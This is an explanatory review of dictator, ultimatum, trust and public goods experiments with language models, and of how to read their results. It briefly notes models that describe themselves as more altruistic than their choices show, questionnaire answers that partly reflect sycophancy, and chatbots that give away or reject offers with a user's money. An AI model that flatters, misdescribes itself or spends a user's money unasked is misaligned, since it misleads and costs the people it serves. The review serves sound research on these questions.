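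The result on taking is harder to interpret. If 60 out of 100 people take something, 29 percent fewer would be about 43 out of 100, so the models may still have taken quite often. Testing List's explanation on models would require knowing how far each model's own gifts fell when taking became possible, but the press accounts compare the models only with people.

The date of the models is also uncertain. "GPT-4-mini", which Rambler lists among the most generous, is not an OpenAI model name and probably means GPT-4o mini or GPT-4.1 mini. Matkin presented what seems to be an earlier stage of the work, based on 9,000 runs, in July 2025, according to IDLab's *Behavior Analysis of LLM-Based AI Agents in a Trust Game* (2025), a seminar announcement that describes a dictator game despite its title. The results therefore probably describe models from mid-2025 or earlier. The newest models named in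 the other dictator studies discussed here also date from 2025, so it is unclear whether models released in 2026 give in the same way.

### The reasons models write

Shenkman and colleagues also analyzed the models' explanations for their choices. Models that gave more tended to write about trust, fairness or equality, while explanations for smaller gifts mentioned "rationality" or "maximum for myself". Parshakov and colleagues found a similar pattern in their five models. Gifts were larger when the explanation mentioned equality and justice, and smaller when it mentioned rationality or emphasized "the opponent", a word that suggests a contest.

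The association arises partly because "equal" is the ordinary word for a $5 split of $10, so a model that has just given that amount will naturally mention equality when it explains its choice. If the explanation comes after the number, it can't have influenced the choice.

If a model explains its choice before stating how much it gives, the explanation may affect the amount. A researcher could test this by writing the first sentence of the explanation, for example about fairness in half of the runs and about rationality in the other half, and then comparing the gifts. This would show whether the words influence the choice, though the supplied sentence may also act as a hint about the desired answer.

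### Changing the recipient

In a study released in January 2023, Tim Johnson and Nick Obradovich ran one of the first dictator games with language models. They used OpenAI models from before GPT-4. The payoffs were tokens, the units in which customers pay to use such models. In a first task, each model chose its own payoff from a range, and its choice affected nobody else. Only the most capable model chose the highest payoff in most trials, doing so in 92 percent of them.

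The models then played dictator games in which the recipient was another AI agent, the human experimenter or an anonymous charity. The model that had done best at maximizing its own payoff was also the most generous, and it shared at rates similar to people's. But it gave substantially less to the experimenter or the charity than to other AI agents.

The first task makes the gifts easier to interpret. A model that chooses amounts at random will often give something away, and a researcher might mistake this for generosity. The most capable model usually took the maximum when only its own payoff was at stake, so its gifts were probably a response to the recipient. The weaker models didn't pass this check, so their gifts are little evidence of generosity.

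It is less certain that the model favored other AI agents *because* they were AI. An experimenter differs from an ordinary human participant in that she runs the study and supplies the tokens, and she may have less use for them than another AI agent would. A cleaner comparison would describe the recipient as "another participant, who is a person" in one version and "another participant, who is an AI system" in the other, and change nothing else.

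Later models show the opposite pattern in a related game. In *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?* (Araujo and Uhlig, 2026), models playing the ultimatum game gave up more money when the other player was human than when it was an AI. This doesn't directly contradict the earlier result, because a proposer may offer a person more to avoid having a low offer rejected, which a dictator doesn't have to worry about. Running the dictator game with human and AI recipients would show how much of the difference remains when the recipient can't reject the offer.

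### The objection that giving costs nothing

Economists take a gift in the dictator game as evidence of altruism because the dictator gives up money she could have spent. A language model loses nothing, whatever number it writes. Parshakov accepts this point about his own results, and told Rambler that models have no preferences, emotions or motivation of their own and that it is more accurate to speak of behavior that looks altruistic within the task.

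If the objection is right, selfish answers are equally uninformative, because a model that keeps all $100 gains nothing. Generous and selfish answers would then both mainly reflect which responses training has made likely after such a prompt. For an assistant trained to be helpful and considerate, the likely response is often one that sounds fair.

Johnson and Obradovich tried to answer the objection by paying the models in tokens. This gives the choice a real consequence, but the consequence may not matter to the model. A model can choose the largest number in 92 percent of trials because it has learned that people prefer more to less. A researcher could make the consequence more concrete by giving a model a limited budget for finishing a task and letting it pass some of the budget to another agent. Giving would then make the model more likely to fail at something it was trained to do.

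Another reply is that some experimenters have also asked people to divide imaginary sums, and the answers can still show what people consider fair. On this view, models should be compared with people who played without real money. This comparison is more even, but people can imagine losing money because they have lost it before, while a model has only descriptions of such losses to draw on.

The most useful reply is to drop the claim about the model's inner concern and study what the model does with someone else's money. Niszczota and Antoniou study language models that make the dictator's choice on a person's behalf. Any gift then comes out of the user's money, so a tendency to give away half matters to the user whether or not the model cares about anyone.

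Calling this tendency altruism would be misleading, however, because generosity means giving away one's own money, and an agent who gives away a client's money without permission may be failing in his duty. The prompt should therefore specify whose money it is. If a model gives half of "your $100" and also half of "the $100 that belongs to the user you represent", its choice doesn't depend on whose money it is. The game is still worth running, if only because models often describe themselves as more altruistic than their choices suggest.

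### What an equal split can show

The simplest model of altruism doesn't actually predict an equal split. Suppose a dictator counts each dollar of her own as 1 and each dollar of the other player's as *a*. If she gives *g* out of $100, the outcome is worth

value = (100 − *g*) + *a* × *g*

If *a* is less than 1, each dollar she gives lowers the total value, so she gives nothing. If *a* is greater than 1, she gives everything. Giving half is a best choice only if *a* equals 1, and then every other split is equally good.

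A social norm, by contrast, predicts an equal split easily. In a simple version of the norm-based theory that Niszczota and Antoniou describe, each dollar below $50 costs the dictator *k* in discomfort:

value = (100 − *g*) − *k* × (50 − *g*), for gifts up to $50

She gives $50 if *k* is greater than 1 and nothing if it is less than 1. This matches the clusters of gifts at zero and at half, even though the formula gives no weight to the recipient's money. Inequality aversion can also produce an equal split, as can a form of altruism in which a dollar matters more to whoever has less.

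Tripling the gift distinguishes some of these possibilities. Suppose a dictator has $100, and the other player starts with nothing and receives $3 for each dollar the dictator gives.

| What the dictator aims for | Gift | Dictator keeps | Recipient gets |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| The most for herself | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| Equal payoffs | $25 | $75 | $75 |
| Half of the original sum | $50 | $50 | $150 |
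| The largest total | $100 | $0 | $300 |

A model that gives $50 in both the ordinary and the tripled game is probably following a rule to give half. A model that drops to $25 in the tripled game is responding to the payoffs and is likely aiming for equality. A model that gives more as the multiplier rises is responding to how much the recipient gains, which is closer to altruism in the everyday sense. Reasoning models may adjust better simply because they can work out the amounts first, so researchers should check separately that a model can calculate both payoffs.

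An equal split in the ordinary game therefore shows that the model isn't maximizing its own payoff under that prompt. If the split persists across many wordings, it also predicts the model's next answer in similar games well. But it can't show whether the recipient's welfare affects the choice, and neither can more runs of the same prompt. To find out, researchers can look for the cause inside the model, as *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* does, or change the situation and see whether the gift changes.

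One such change is to let the recipient refuse the offer, as in the ultimatum game. Only five of the ten models that Polachek and colleagues tested offered more in that game than in the dictator game. The other five may have held firmly to a particular split, or they may not have accounted for what the other player might do.

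## Measuring fairness with the ultimatum game

A proposer in the ultimatum game who cares only about money may still offer a lot, because a rejected offer earns her nothing. Suppose responders accept an offer of $20 out of $100 with probability 0.3, accept $40 with probability 0.9 and always accept $50. The proposer's expected earnings are the amount she keeps multiplied by the probability of acceptance.

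| Offer | Proposer keeps | Probability of acceptance | Expected earnings |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| $20 | $80 | 0.3 | $24 |
| $40 | $60 | 0.9 | $54 |
| $50 | $50 | 1 | $50 |

A selfish proposer who knows these probabilities offers $40. An equal split would cost her only $4 on average, so she may offer $50 if she dislikes risk. Neither offer shows that she cares about fairness.

Researchers can separate fairness from caution by subtracting a model's dictator gift from its ultimatum offer. A model that gives $10 as a dictator and offers $40 as a proposer probably adds the $30 to avoid rejection. A model that chooses $50 in both games may care about fairness, split equally by default, or have missed that the responder can refuse. An offer smaller than the gift is the hardest result to explain, because the risk of rejection gives neither a selfish nor a fair proposer a reason to offer less.

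### Ten models at high stakes

Polachek and colleagues made this comparison with ten models between February 2025 and January 2026. They copied a human experiment that Andersen and colleagues (2011) ran in villages in Northeast India, where low wages made very high stakes affordable. Its 458 proposers divided sums from 20 to 20,000 rupees, the largest worth about 1,600 hours of work. Polachek and colleagues added a sum of 200,000 rupees and a dictator game with similar wording. The table shows each model's results as percentages of the sum, averaged over the five sums.

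| Model | Dictator gift | Ultimatum offer | Difference |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 3.3 | 18.8 | +15.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 22.4 | 37.4 | +15.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 34.1 | 45.3 | +11.2 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 15.1 | 24.9 | +9.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.0 | 3.7 | +3.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 41.0 | 36.7 | −4.3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.8 | 1.5 | −5.3 |
| GPT-4o | 46.2 | 34.7 | −11.5 |
| GPT-4 | 48.8 | 22.5 | −26.3 |
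| Kimi K1.5 | 34.6 | 5.1 | −29.5 |

Three of the five models with a negative difference (GPT-4, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro) date from before 2025. GPT-3.5 also dates from before 2025, but had a positive difference. The exact versions of some newer models are uncertain, because the identifiers in the appendix point to GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 instead of GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.1.

Polachek and colleagues conclude that the five models with a negative difference don't understand the strategic side of the game. The instructions could also explain the difference. In both games, they include the argument that the lowest offer leaves the proposer with the most money. The ultimatum version of this argument is longer and adds that a responder who wants money should accept any positive amount. GPT-4 may have offered less in the ultimatum game because it followed this longer argument. Running both games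 without the advice would show how much of the difference remains.

DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning shows that the advice can strongly influence its offers. In two published examples with 20 rupees, the model wrote that people often reject offers below 20 percent but that the instructions favored offering 1 rupee. It went back and forth before settling on 5, but its most common offer across all runs was 1 rupee.

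The advice also affects the comparison with people. Four models (GPT-4o, GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Sonnet 4.5) offered more than people at every sum used in both studies, and two (DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro) always offered less. But the human proposers offered only 19 percent on average after reading the same advice, which Andersen and colleagues had included to elicit low offers. The usual human average is about twice that, and only GPT-5.1 exceeded it. The other three models may have offered more than the human proposers only because the advice influenced them less.

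As the stakes rose, people's offers fell from 24 percent of the smallest sum to 12 percent of 20,000 rupees. This was reasonable, because their responders became less likely to reject low offers. Gemini 1.5 Pro was the only model whose offers fell steadily, from 5.9 percent to zero. Part of that drop occurs because a token offer of 1 rupee is 5 percent of 20 rupees but only 0.5 percent of 200. Kimi K1.5 always offered 1 rupee out of 20 and out of 200, then averaged 19 percent of 2,000. Sonnet 4.5 always offered 40 percent of 2,000 rupees and 30 percent of 20,000. These jumps look more like switches between a few standard answers than a gradual response to the risk of rejection.

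Small additions to the prompt also changed the models' offers. Telling GPT-4 that it already had 493 rupees lowered its offers by an estimated 15 percentage points, while prior earnings had no significant effect on people's offers. The prompt opened by asking the model to respond as if it were human. Repeating that sentence at the end raised Kimi K1.5's offers by an estimated 30 points and lowered Sonnet 4.5's by 7. Effects of this size could easily change the ranking of the models.

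### Selfish, human-like and altruistic offers

Araujo and Uhlig gave six models a much shorter prompt with no advice about the best offer. They varied the sum from $10 to $10,000, whether the model played for itself or advised a user, and whether the other player was a person or an AI. In separate runs they put the models in the responder's place and asked for the lowest share to accept. The models date from late 2023 to 2025.

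| Model | Average offer (%) | Average minimum acceptable share (%) |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-5 mini | 7.5 | 0.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23.2 | 11.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled, 32B) | 33.1 | 16.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44.1 | 10.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 62.3 | 46.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 67.9 | 36.3 |

Araujo and Uhlig describe three patterns. In the "Spock" pattern, a model keeps nearly everything; in the "human" pattern, it offers a split that people would consider fair; and in the "altruistic" pattern, it gives away well over half. GPT-5 mini was selfish throughout, and Mistral and the small Llama were usually altruistic.

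The other models switched between patterns depending on the players. When Llama 3.3 played for itself against another AI, it offered more than 90 percent. Its offers were about 72 percentage points lower when it advised a user. The DeepSeek model offered people about half at every stake, whether it was playing or advising. Against an AI, its own offers fell from about 54 percent of $10 to about 6 percent of $10,000, according to Araujo and Uhlig's regression. It advised users facing an AI to offer about 10 percent. Gemma advised users facing an AI to offer almost nothing out of $10 but more than 80 percent of $10,000.

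Four of the six models offered more to a person than to an AI. Gemma offered less to a person, and Llama 3.3 offered about the same to both on average. *Ultimatum bargaining* (Ozkes, Hanaki and colleagues, 2024) reports that people, by contrast, generally don't distinguish between human and algorithmic opponents, though they are more willing to give up money when the algorithm's earnings benefit a person. Araujo and Uhlig's prompts don't specify whether anyone benefits from the AI player's share, so a model could reasonably treat that share as wasted or as somebody's income.

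"Altruistic" describes the size of the offers better than the reasons for them. Rejection is the main danger in many of the models' explanations, and in a revised version of the paper, Araujo and Uhlig conclude that the altruistic offers reflect this risk. Mistral, for example, advised a user to keep $1 and offer an AI $9 to make acceptance likely. This is a poor way to make money. The user earns at most $1, whereas an equal split would earn more than that on average if the AI accepted it more than one time in five. Araujo and Uhlig caution that the explanation may not be the real cause of the offer, but the offer still isn't good evidence of concern for the other player.

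The researchers first suggested that post-training on people's preferences had made some models too generous. However, they tested no base models. Their explanation would also have to account for why Llama 3.3 gave away nearly everything in one role but far less in another.

Araujo and Uhlig also estimated how much proposers lost compared with the best possible offer. They assumed that people accept any offer of at least 25 percent and reject anything lower. A proposer can therefore lose by offering too much or too little, so a large loss is not a sign of generosity. GPT-5 mini lost about 92 percent of the attainable payoff when it advised users playing against a person, because most of its offers were too low.

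The extreme patterns may already be disappearing. *Is AI Becoming More Human?* (Gu, 2026) repeated the experiment with ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini Flash and Gemini Pro, and all five offered between 30 and 47 percent on average. Each offered people 4 to 25 points more than it offered AIs. Gu attributes the change to alignment training, but the choice of models could also explain it, since these are commercial chatbots and most of the earlier models were small enough to run on a laptop. It is also unclear how many proposals the study collected, because ten repetitions of each combination would give 800, but Gu reports 6,832.

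### Asking a model what it would reject

A responder's choice reveals attitudes to unfairness more directly than an offer does, because the proposer has already moved. Researchers can ask for a minimum acceptable offer, with a prompt such as this:

> Another player will propose how to divide $100 between the two of you. What is the smallest amount you would accept? If the offer is lower, you both get nothing. Reply with one whole number.

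Researchers can also present one offer at a time and ask the model to accept or reject it. Tak and colleagues did this for every whole-dollar offer below half the total.

Asking a model for the lowest offer it would accept takes only one answer, which researchers can also use to estimate inequality aversion. But this method assumes that the model would accept every offer above its threshold and reject every offer below it. Presenting the model with individual offers can show that this assumption is false. In *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans* (2022), the smaller models accepted fair and unfair offers at the same rate. If the researchers had asked those models for a threshold, they would still have received a number that looked like a preference. Researchers who use both methods can check whether the results agree. For example, if 60 percent of a model's stated thresholds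 are $20 or lower, it should accept about 60 percent of $20 offers.

The thresholds in Araujo and Uhlig's experiment ranged from almost nothing to almost half. GPT-5 mini accepted practically any positive amount, as a selfish player would. Gemma, the DeepSeek model and Llama 3.3 had average thresholds of 10 to 17 percent, so they would often accept a 20 percent offer, which many people would turn down. Mistral usually rejected offers below about half. So did the small Llama, except when it played for itself against another AI. Both had higher thresholds than people, who almost always accept 40 percent.

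Other studies also found models that rarely reject unfair offers. Ferraz, Olah and colleagues (2025), in *When Artificial Minds Negotiate*, compared 17 open models with 4,166 people and used prompts to give the models more or less selfish personalities. More selfish people rejected more offers, but the models accepted 75 to 92 percent of offers regardless of the personality they were given. *How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?* (2024) tested GPT-4 and other models. As responders, these models sometimes accepted unfair splits immediately when the sum was large. People behave similarly when the stakes are high.

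Thresholds can also show whether a model applies the same standard in both roles. *Social preferences or moral concerns* (2025) cites a finding that human responders are more likely to reject offers lower than those they would have made themselves. All six of Araujo and Uhlig's models offered more on average than they demanded. However, the DeepSeek model advised users to offer an AI about 10 percent. When it was the AI responding to a person, its threshold ranged from about 27 percent of $10 to about 13 percent of $10,000, so it would have rejected the offer it recommended at every stake.

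### What a rejection means when no money is lost

A model loses nothing by rejecting an offer, so its rejection can't show how much it would sacrifice for fairness. At most, the rejection shows that the model treats the offer as one a responder should refuse.

If models lose no real money by rejecting an offer, those that dislike unfairness should reject more often than people who do lose money. The lack of real stakes therefore doesn't explain why so many models accept. GPT-5 mini accepted almost every offer. Its answers probably reflect the textbook argument that something is better than nothing, which it could follow without caring about money or fairness.

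Some models respond to the cost that the prompt describes. All five chatbots that Gu tested would accept a smaller share of the sum when the stakes were higher. People do too, but a model could produce this result by predicting how people would answer.

When a chatbot acts for someone else, rejecting an offer costs that person money. Gu found that acceptance thresholds were 11 to 26 points higher when a chatbot acted for a person. If this raised the threshold from 20 to 35 percent, the chatbot would reject an offer of $25 out of $100, and its user would get nothing instead of $25. Some users would want that and others would be angry, so a chatbot that bargains for people should first ask them whether to reject low offers.

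### Prompting for beliefs about the other player

A good offer depends on what the responder will accept, so a model might bargain better if the prompt makes it think about the responder first. *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors* (Yadav, Lan and colleagues, 2025) tested this in 2,700 games between copies of the same model. The six models included GPT-4o, o3-mini and Llama 3.3 70B. The prompts made each player greedy, fair or selfless. They also asked it to answer without reasoning, to reason step by step, or to consider its own beliefs and aims, the other player's, or both.

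The players had up to five rounds to agree on how to split $10. Rejecting an offer in the first four rounds led to another offer and cost nothing, so it was more a bargaining move than a punishment.

Yadav and colleagues measured how far each choice was from what they expected of a person with the assigned character. They expected a greedy proposer to keep at least 70 percent, a fair one exactly half and a selfless one at most 30 percent. Compared with step-by-step reasoning, thinking about the other player brought first offers 0.16 closer to these targets (probably 16 cents), and answering without reasoning brought them 0.14 closer. For accepted offers, considering both players worked best, and answering without reasoning was worse than reasoning step by step. But most effects of the reasoning method weren't robust when the analysis allowed for similarities between related games.

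The assigned character had a more reliable effect. Two fair players always reached an agreement, almost always on the first offer. In a correction from October 2026, Yadav and colleagues report that greedy proposers chose a greedy strategy in 896 of 899 opening offers. On average, these proposers still ended up with 60 to 64 percent of the money, less than the target. The targets are only a rough guide to human behavior, since a fair proposer who offers 40 percent, the usual human average, counts as missing the target by 10 points.

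A more direct test of strategic understanding would put the acceptance probabilities in the prompt. With the probabilities in the first table, a selfish proposer offers $40. If the prompt instead gives a 90% chance that a responder accepts $20, a selfish proposer should offer $20, which earns $72 on average. A model that understands this and still offers $50 isn't doing so to avoid rejection.

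## Measuring trust and reciprocity with the trust game

The trustee in the trust game can't refuse what the trustor sends, but the trustor has to predict how much she will get back. At the average human return ratio of 0.372, sending $5 out of $10 earns her only 58 cents. If the trustee returns 30 percent, she loses 50 cents.

The break-even ratio of one third is about a third of a standard deviation below the human average. If the averages of human experiments are roughly normally distributed, trustors lose money on average in more than a third of experiments. A selfish trustor who has accurate expectations and dislikes risk therefore has little reason to send anything. If a model sends $5 anyway, a researcher needs further tests to find out why.

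### Separating trust from generosity and risk

A prompt for the trustor could read:

> You have $10, and so does another player. You may send the other player any whole number of dollars. Each dollar you send becomes $3. The other player then decides how much to return to you. Reply with one whole number from 0 to 10. Write nothing else.

It's safer not to name the game in the prompt. Dong and colleagues' basic prompt opens by calling the task a standard trust-game experiment, which may lead a model to recall published results.

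The researcher measures generosity with a dictator version of the game, in which the money still triples but the other player can't return any. If a model sends $6 in the trust game and $5 in the dictator version, only $1 of the $6 is due to the possible return.

Researchers can measure a model's attitude to risk by having a random device decide the return, with the same odds as a human trustee. A model whose choices depend only on risk sends the same amount in both cases. If the amounts differ, the model is responding to who or what decides the return.

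The researcher can also ask how much the model expects back if it sends all $10. A selfish trustor who doesn't mind risk sends everything if she expects $15 back and nothing if she expects $9. The question belongs in a separate request, because models in an earlier experiment contributed more after stating their expectations.

### An early comparison with people

*Can Large Language Model Agents Simulate Human Trust Behavior?* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2024) used several of these controls to test GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and smaller models such as Llama 2 and Vicuna. The models played as 53 personas that GPT-4 had written, each with a name, age, gender, address, job and background.

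The first two of the six games were the trust game and its dictator version. In the third, the trustor could keep $10 or rely on a trustee. There was a stated probability that the trustee would leave both players with $15; otherwise the trustor got $8. The fourth replaced the trustee's decision with chance. The fifth offered a choice between a fixed sum and a 46 percent chance of winning, with the win depending on either a person or a gamble. The sixth was a trust game played over several rounds.

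| Measure | People | GPT-4 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Average sent when the trustee can return money | $6.0 | $6.9 |
| Average sent when nothing can come back | $3.6 | $6.3 |
| Share relying on a person with a 46% chance | 54% | 72% |
| Share taking a gamble with a 46% chance | 29% | 21% |

Xie and colleagues counted a model as similar to people if the same factors changed its choices in the same direction and its play over several rounds showed the same patterns. GPT-4 did well by this standard, and the smaller models did worse.

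But meeting the standard shows little about the size of these effects. People sent $2.40 more when they could get something back, while GPT-4 sent only 60 cents more. GPT-4 still sent about nine tenths of its usual amount when nothing could come back, so most of what it sent is better described as generosity than as trust. In the lottery comparison, GPT-4 showed the larger effect. Replacing the gamble with a person raised the share who took the risk by 25 percentage points among people and by 51 among GPT-4's personas.

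Xie and colleagues also prompted each persona to write down its beliefs, desires and intentions before choosing an amount. They took the match between these texts and the amounts as evidence that the models weren't sending money at random. *The AI in the Mirror* (2025) objects that such texts are unreliable explanations of what a model does. A cautious text followed by a small transfer suggests that the amount isn't random, but the model may only be completing the story of a cautious person.

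### What models expect a trustee to return

Yan and colleagues measured expectations in 20 models between November 2025 and January 2026. They wanted to know what return ratio a model expects before it has seen any evidence, and how sure it is. They repeatedly fed each model's answers back to it:

1. They chose a starting return ratio, for example 0.9.
2. A program simulated five trustees who received $3, $9, $15, $21 and $27 and returned each dollar with a probability of 0.9.
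3. The model saw these five transactions and predicted what fraction the next trustee would return.
4. The program used that prediction as the new ratio, simulated five new transactions and asked again, for 30 rounds in total.

They used nine starting ratios from 0.1 to 0.9 and ran 30 chains from each, which gave 270 chains per model.

The method works because each prediction combines the evidence with the language model's prior expectations. If those expectations have the same average and spread as the human data, Yan and colleagues' statistical model gives them as much weight as about 17 observed dollars, compared with 75 dollars in the five transactions. Each round then moves the average prediction 17/92, or about 18 percent, of the way toward the prior average of 0.372. Chains that start at 0.9 would average 0.80 after one round, 0.44 after ten and 0.38 after twenty. The real chains also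 typically settled within 20 rounds.

GPT-4.1 came closest to the human distribution, with a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.130. This measure is 0 for identical distributions and grows when a model often gives answers that are rare among people. The expectations stated by GPT-5.2 and Grok-4.1-Fast were below the human average. The answers from Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3.1-70B had two peaks, so their averages describe them poorly.

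The averages are probably more reliable than these distances. A chain recovers the full distribution only if each answer is a random draw from the model's expectations, but the prompt asks for a prediction. A model that always gave its single best estimate would appear more certain than it is. In the example above, its answers would have a standard deviation of about 0.08 instead of 0.114.

It is also unclear how well these expectations describe the models' own behavior, because the prompt asks about other players. Yan and colleagues put GPT-4.1 in the trustee's place and predicted its returns from its expectations and one earlier transaction. The typical error was 0.119, compared with 0.127 when they used the human distribution and 0.161 when they treated all ratios as equally likely. The model's expectations thus predicted its returns only slightly better than the human distribution did,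 and they report this check only for GPT-4.1. GPT-5.2's low expectations therefore don't show that it would return less money itself.

The description of the trustor also affects how much GPT-4.1 returns. Its expected return ratio was about 0.18 for a trustor described as neither warm nor competent, 0.20 for one who was only competent, 0.35 for one who was only warm and 0.45 for one who was both.

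### Measuring the trustee separately

A dictator game with the same holdings can show whether a trustee is repaying trust or just sharing. If both players start with $10 and the trustor sends $5, which is tripled, the trustee has $25 and the trustor $5. The comparison prompt gives the model $25 and the other player $5, leaves out the transfer, and lets the model give up to $15. If the model gives $4 here but returns $7 in the trust game, the extra $3 is a response to having been trusted.

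The amount sent needs to vary too. *Modeling Human Behavior with Type Vectors Using AI* (2026) has separate prompts for the two roles, which it calls investor and banker. In the banker's prompt, the investor has sent $50 out of $100, and it has grown to $150. Returning $50 repays the investment and leaves both players with $100, so we can't tell from that answer whether the model was aiming to repay the investor or to equalize the totals. If the investor had sent all $100, repaying it would take $100 and equalizing the totals would take $150.

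The banker's prompt also states that each player's goal is to earn more, while the investor's prompt doesn't mention a goal. A model that sends a lot as the investor but returns little as the banker may just be following the goal stated in the banker's prompt.

*Social preferences with unstable interactive reasoning* (Ou, Eikmans and colleagues, 2025) found that models can resemble people in one role and differ from them in the other. The study tested ChatGPT-4, Claude and Bard through their public websites between November 2023 and January 2024, so the results are dated despite the later publication. Both players started with 12 points, and the trustor could send 0, 4, 8 or 12. In a single round without personas, all three chatbots sent about half, which did not differ significantly from what people sent. As trustees, they returned 23 to 32 percent of the points they held, compared with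 17 percent for people.

These shares include the trustee's own 12 points, so they aren't return ratios. After a transfer of 8 points, the trustee holds 36, and the trustor breaks even if the trustee returns 22 percent of them. At the average shares, a human trustee would return about 6 points, leaving the trustor with a loss, while the chatbots would return between 8 and 12, usually giving the trustor a gain.

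The human benchmark is narrow, however, because it comes from 82 women in an experiment on the effects of testosterone. Their choices also varied about twice as much as each chatbot's, so they behaved differently from the chatbots as trustors even though the averages were similar.

### Reciprocity over several rounds

In a repeated game, the trustor can send more after a generous return, and the trustee can return more after a generous transfer. Ou and colleagues estimated both reactions in a game of six rounds and in a version that a die roll could end early. The table shows how many percentage points more each player sent or returned when the other player's share rose by 10 percentage points.

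| Player | Trustor, six rounds | Trustor, die version | Trustee, six rounds | Trustee, die version |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| People | +14.3 | no data | +3.2 | no data |
| ChatGPT-4 | +0.3 | 0.0 | +0.2 | +1.1 |
| Bard | −0.5 | +0.7 | +0.3 | −1.5 |
| Claude | −2.3 | −1.4 | +1.0 | +0.6 |

People reacted much more strongly than the chatbots did. Ou and colleagues conclude that the chatbots' reactions were random rather than stable. That fits Bard, whose reaction changed direction in both roles. It fits Claude less well, because as a trustor Claude sent less after a generous return in both versions, which is the opposite of what people do.

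Each request had a chatbot play both trustor and trustee in five repeated games, which may explain some of the weak reactions. In Xie and colleagues' repeated game, the two players had different personas, and GPT-4 looked more reciprocal. The return ratio stayed roughly stable in 14 of 16 pairs, so the trustee returned more when it received more. For GPT-3.5, this was true of 9 pairs.

If players send and return more money over repeated rounds, that alone is weak evidence of reciprocity. In *Modeling Earth-Scale Human-Like Societies with One Billion Agents* (2025), both amounts rose steadily over seven rounds, but the simulated players could have become more generous without reacting to each other. A researcher can test for reciprocity by scripting the trustee to return a lot in half of the runs and little in the other half, then comparing how much the model sends next.

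### When stated trust and money diverge

Asking a model whether it trusts someone takes less effort than running these games, but the answers can be misleading. In *Building and Measuring Trust Between Large Language Models*, Buyl, Fettach and colleagues (2025) compared the two approaches in July 2025 with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. They tried to build trust between two copies of a model through small talk, prewritten friendly conversations, or a system prompt that described an existing relationship.

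They then measured trust in three ways. The first was an 18-item questionnaire adapted from a psychological scale for close relationships. The second was 36 decisions about money, with budgets of $10, $1,000 and $100,000. The third was how often the other copy persuaded the model to change its answer to a contested question.

Small talk made GPT-4o report much more faith in the other AI, but efforts to build trust hardly raised its investments. DeepSeek's questionnaire answers barely changed, yet it invested less after such efforts when the stakes were higher. Across ways of building trust, the correlations between the three measures ranged from low to strongly negative. Buyl and colleagues suspect that the questionnaire partly measures sycophancy, the tendency of models to tell people what they want to hear.

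These correlations compare ways of building trust. They mean that a conversation can change a model's reported trust without changing its decisions about money in the same way, not that models with higher reported trust generally invest less. Only two of the twelve types of money decision closely resemble a trust game. The others include dividing a sum, contributing to a joint project and lending at a fixed interest rate. GPT-4o already scored 79 percent of the maximum at $10 without any trust-building, so its score had little room to rise.

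Mannekote, Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?*, studied a different kind of stated belief. They asked Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.1 70B and Gemma 2 27B, all from 2024, how traits such as age or openness affect people's trust. The same models then played the trustor as 50 personas with these traits. For example, if a model's answer was that older people trust more, its older personas should send more money.

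Mannekote and colleagues compared the stated and actual order of the groups with a rank correlation, which is 1 if the orders match and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. They took the median over nine traits.

| How they asked for the belief | Gemma 2 27B | Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Effect on trust, game not mentioned | 0.80 | 0.49 | 0.80 |
| Effect on trust, after reading the rules | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
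| Dollars each group would send | 0.83 | 0.50 | 0.00 |

Explaining the game first didn't help. The median correlations are rough because some traits have very few levels. A trait with two levels, such as citizenship, can only give a correlation of 1 or −1. When predicting dollar amounts, the models also exaggerated how much the traits mattered. For openness, the predicted and actual shares of the variance differed by more than 50 percentage points in all three models.

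Including a model's own beliefs in the role-playing prompt raised the correlation to 0.80 for the larger Llama and 1.00 for the smaller one, but Gemma's fell to zero. When Mannekote and colleagues altered the beliefs slightly, none of the models followed the altered beliefs well, with correlations of 0.30 or less. Researchers therefore can't count on correcting a simulation by telling the model how a group behaves. The models' forecasts of their own transfers were also generally less accurate for rounds further ahead, even when the trustee returned a fixed amount. Mannekote and colleagues suggest that reasoning models might be more consistent, but they didn't test any.

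Even a model's forecast of how much the trustee will return may not explain how much the model sends. In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) trained copies of Qwen3-32B on documents describing AI users as either helpful or exploitative, then compared them. They asked for the expected return in a separate request and also ran the dictator and random-device versions of the game.

Both kinds of copy saw a record of ten exchanges in which an AI user had returned generous amounts. Both predicted that they would get about $15 back if they sent $10, a profit of $5. The copies trained on helpful users sent about $8.60, but the others sent only $3.70. Something other than the predicted return must account for the difference.

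A general dislike of risk doesn't explain it either. The copies trained on exploitative users sent 8 cents to a person with a record of very low returns, but $7.19 to a random device with the same record. They were evidently reacting to who controlled the return, though sending $7.19 to a device that returns so little is a poor investment. Generosity may explain part of the difference. In the dictator version, the copies trained on helpful users gave more to an AI user on average, but the results for the other copies varied considerably between training runs.

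The questionnaire didn't predict behavior any better. The copies trained on exploitative users reported less trust in people, yet they sent more to a stranger than the original Qwen model did. A second model, OLMo 3.1 32B, didn't show this mismatch, but its forecasts were misleading in another way. The copies trained on exploitative users expected slightly more back than the others ($13.20 against $12.60), which would suggest more trust, but they sent a stranger only $1.10, while the others sent $3.40.

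## Measuring cooperation and punishment with public goods games

In the trust game, a model can reward or punish one other player through the amount it sends or returns. In a public goods game, a contribution affects the whole group. If one of four players contributes nothing, the others can respond by contributing less in the next round, but that also hurts the players who did contribute. Researchers can add a way to reward or punish individual players, and this choice, like several others in the design, affects what they can infer from a contribution.

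### Choosing the rounds, the record and the price of punishment

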